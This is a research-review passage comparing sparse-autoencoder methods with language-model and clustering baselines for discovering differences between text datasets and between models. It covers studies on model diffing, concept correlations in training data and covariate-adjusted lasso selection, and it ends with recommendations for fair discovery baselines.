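Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest activation of each of about 65,000 SAE latents in each text. To compare two collections, they looked for latents that were active in more texts from one than the other. Their baselines used language models to list differences between pairs of texts, then summarised or clustered the lists. On outputs from different chatbots, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average than the baselines' did, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much.

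They also looked for pairs of concepts that tend to occur together. If p(i) is the share of texts with latent i and p(i, j) is the share with both i and j, they score a pair by

log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / −log p(i, j)

which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together. They kept pairs with high scores and dissimilar descriptions, to avoid obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet". In one test, they added ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

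The same method found an odd correlation in the data used to train the Tulu 3 language model. Responses to mathematical prompts tended to contain the word "hope", because many of them included the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had missed this correlation. Jiang and colleagues then gave Tulu 3 new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, sometimes on programming questions too. The discovery is convincing because nobody would have trained a probe for this correlation and the researchers confirmed it without relying on the latents.

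Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave the language model a better procedure. For each prompt, the language model listed the differences between two models' responses. The researchers then clustered the differences by meaning and had a language model summarise each cluster as one hypothesis. For comparison, they adapted Jiang and colleagues' SAE method. They generated hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts and tested those hypotheses on 500 others.

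Kempf and colleagues also changed the scoring. Jiang and colleagues had measured how much more often a behaviour appears in one model than in the other. A behaviour that appears in 10% of response pairs, always in the same model, gives a difference of 10 percentage points, but so does one that applies to every pair and points to that model only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues separately report frequency (how often a hypothesis applies) and accuracy (how often it then identifies the right model).

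Across three pairs of models, the SAE method and the language-model method produced hypotheses with similar accuracy and frequency, and language models rated them about equally interesting. The hypotheses differed mainly in how abstract they were. When a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language-model method reported that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw the tables. The SAE method missed that one retrained model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68, but it was the only one to explicitly report the newer Gemini's greater use of mathematical notation.

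Researchers had trained one of the models to assume that the user is female. Neither method found this behaviour. Both methods read only the responses, which never stated the assumption explicitly. An SAE trained on that model's own activations might have found it. That possibility is a better reason to use SAEs than any advantage in reading ordinary text, but the experiment didn't test it.

These studies conflict on how well SAEs find differences between models. Much of the SAE's reported advantage there disappeared against a better baseline, as it had with pooled probes. Kempf and colleagues didn't repeat the search for correlations. Latents make it easy to count billions of pairs in that search, but a language model has to notice the correlations while reading, which is hard.

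### Choosing the right comparison within a dataset

Even a good list of latents can produce unhelpful hypotheses if the researcher selects from it badly. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give the example of language about national parks. The issue isn't partisan, but the language predicts a politician's party because public land is spread unevenly across US states. A lasso will select a latent for this language, and the latent will pass a test on held-out speeches from the same states.

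Xu and colleagues studied the problem using summaries of bills, divided into two groups, A and B. The groups differed in which subtopics they covered within six broader topics, and the task was to find the three differences within social policy. The researchers then made social policy rarer in A and more common in B, so that the overall difference in topic could hide the three subtopic differences. The table gives the average F1 between the planted differences and the hypotheses each method produced.

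| Method | Equal shares | 35% in A | 20% in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told the topics | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| SAE with ordinary lasso | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SAE with adjusted lasso | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Random reference | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Oracle reference | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The language model and the ordinary SAE method did about equally well when the shares were equal. When the shares were unequal, the SAE method did no better than the random reference, and the language model did worse. The test puts the ordinary lasso at a disadvantage because it searches for any difference between the groups, but only differences in social policy count.

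The adjusted lasso uses the same latents, but it subtracts the average for texts on the same topic from each latent's value and from the group label, and it gives rarer topics more weight. This more than doubled the F1 in both unequal conditions. The right latents were therefore already available, and the problem was how they were selected. Similarly, choosing latents by their descriptions made SAEs look worse in detection tests. The experiment also shows a practical advantage of a fixed list of latents, since a researcher can make such adjustments with standard statistics, while it is harder to make a language model apply them as it reads.

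### What a fair discovery baseline needs

The fairest baseline for detection was a well-tuned probe given the same labels and tokens. A baseline for discovery should likewise get the same texts, outcome and budget as the sparse autoencoder. The same language model should describe what each method finds, and another model or a group of people should check those descriptions on new texts.

Clustering belongs in every such comparison because it takes little compute and, like an SAE, needs no labels. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, give a reason to prefer SAEs. They looked for the kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another, and wanted each word to belong to several groups, whereas ordinary clustering puts it in only one. Using an SAE, they found, for example, that larger models are better at predicting archaic spellings. Their argument is plausible but untested,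 because they judged the results mostly by inspection and didn't run a clustering method on the same data. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that could serve as a clustering baseline. It clusters prompts, asks a language model how two models' responses differ within each cluster, and then tests whether the proposed difference can tell the responses apart.

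A researcher should also train a probe on the outcome and have a language model describe the passages that the probe scores highest in a large corpus. This would show whether the outcome depends on one dominant cue, as in the punctuation case, or on several that need separating. The researcher could then remove the first cue from the data, train another probe, and repeat until nothing predictive is left. This would give the probe a fair chance to produce a list, and the studies above didn't try it.

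The language model that reads the data should be a strong current one. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o mini, and Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash to save money. Newer models can read more text at once and reason about it better, so these results may understate what direct reading can find. Cost still matters, especially for someone who wants to ask many questions of millions of documents, because an SAE has to process each document only once.

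A study that tests only the hypotheses each method proposes can make a cautious method look excellent even if it misses most of what is there. Planting differences in the data solves this, because the researchers then know every right answer. Researchers can also guard against false discoveries by fixing the list of candidate concepts before they look at the outcomes. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats the concepts of an SAE trained on an outside corpus as such a list and recommends testing them together. A researcher who tests 1,000 fixed concepts at the usual 5% level should expect about 50 false discoveries if none of them matters, and can correct for this. When a language model proposes hypotheses after reading the outcomes, nobody knows how many alternatives it considered, so the only reliable protection is to test the hypotheses on texts it wasn't given.
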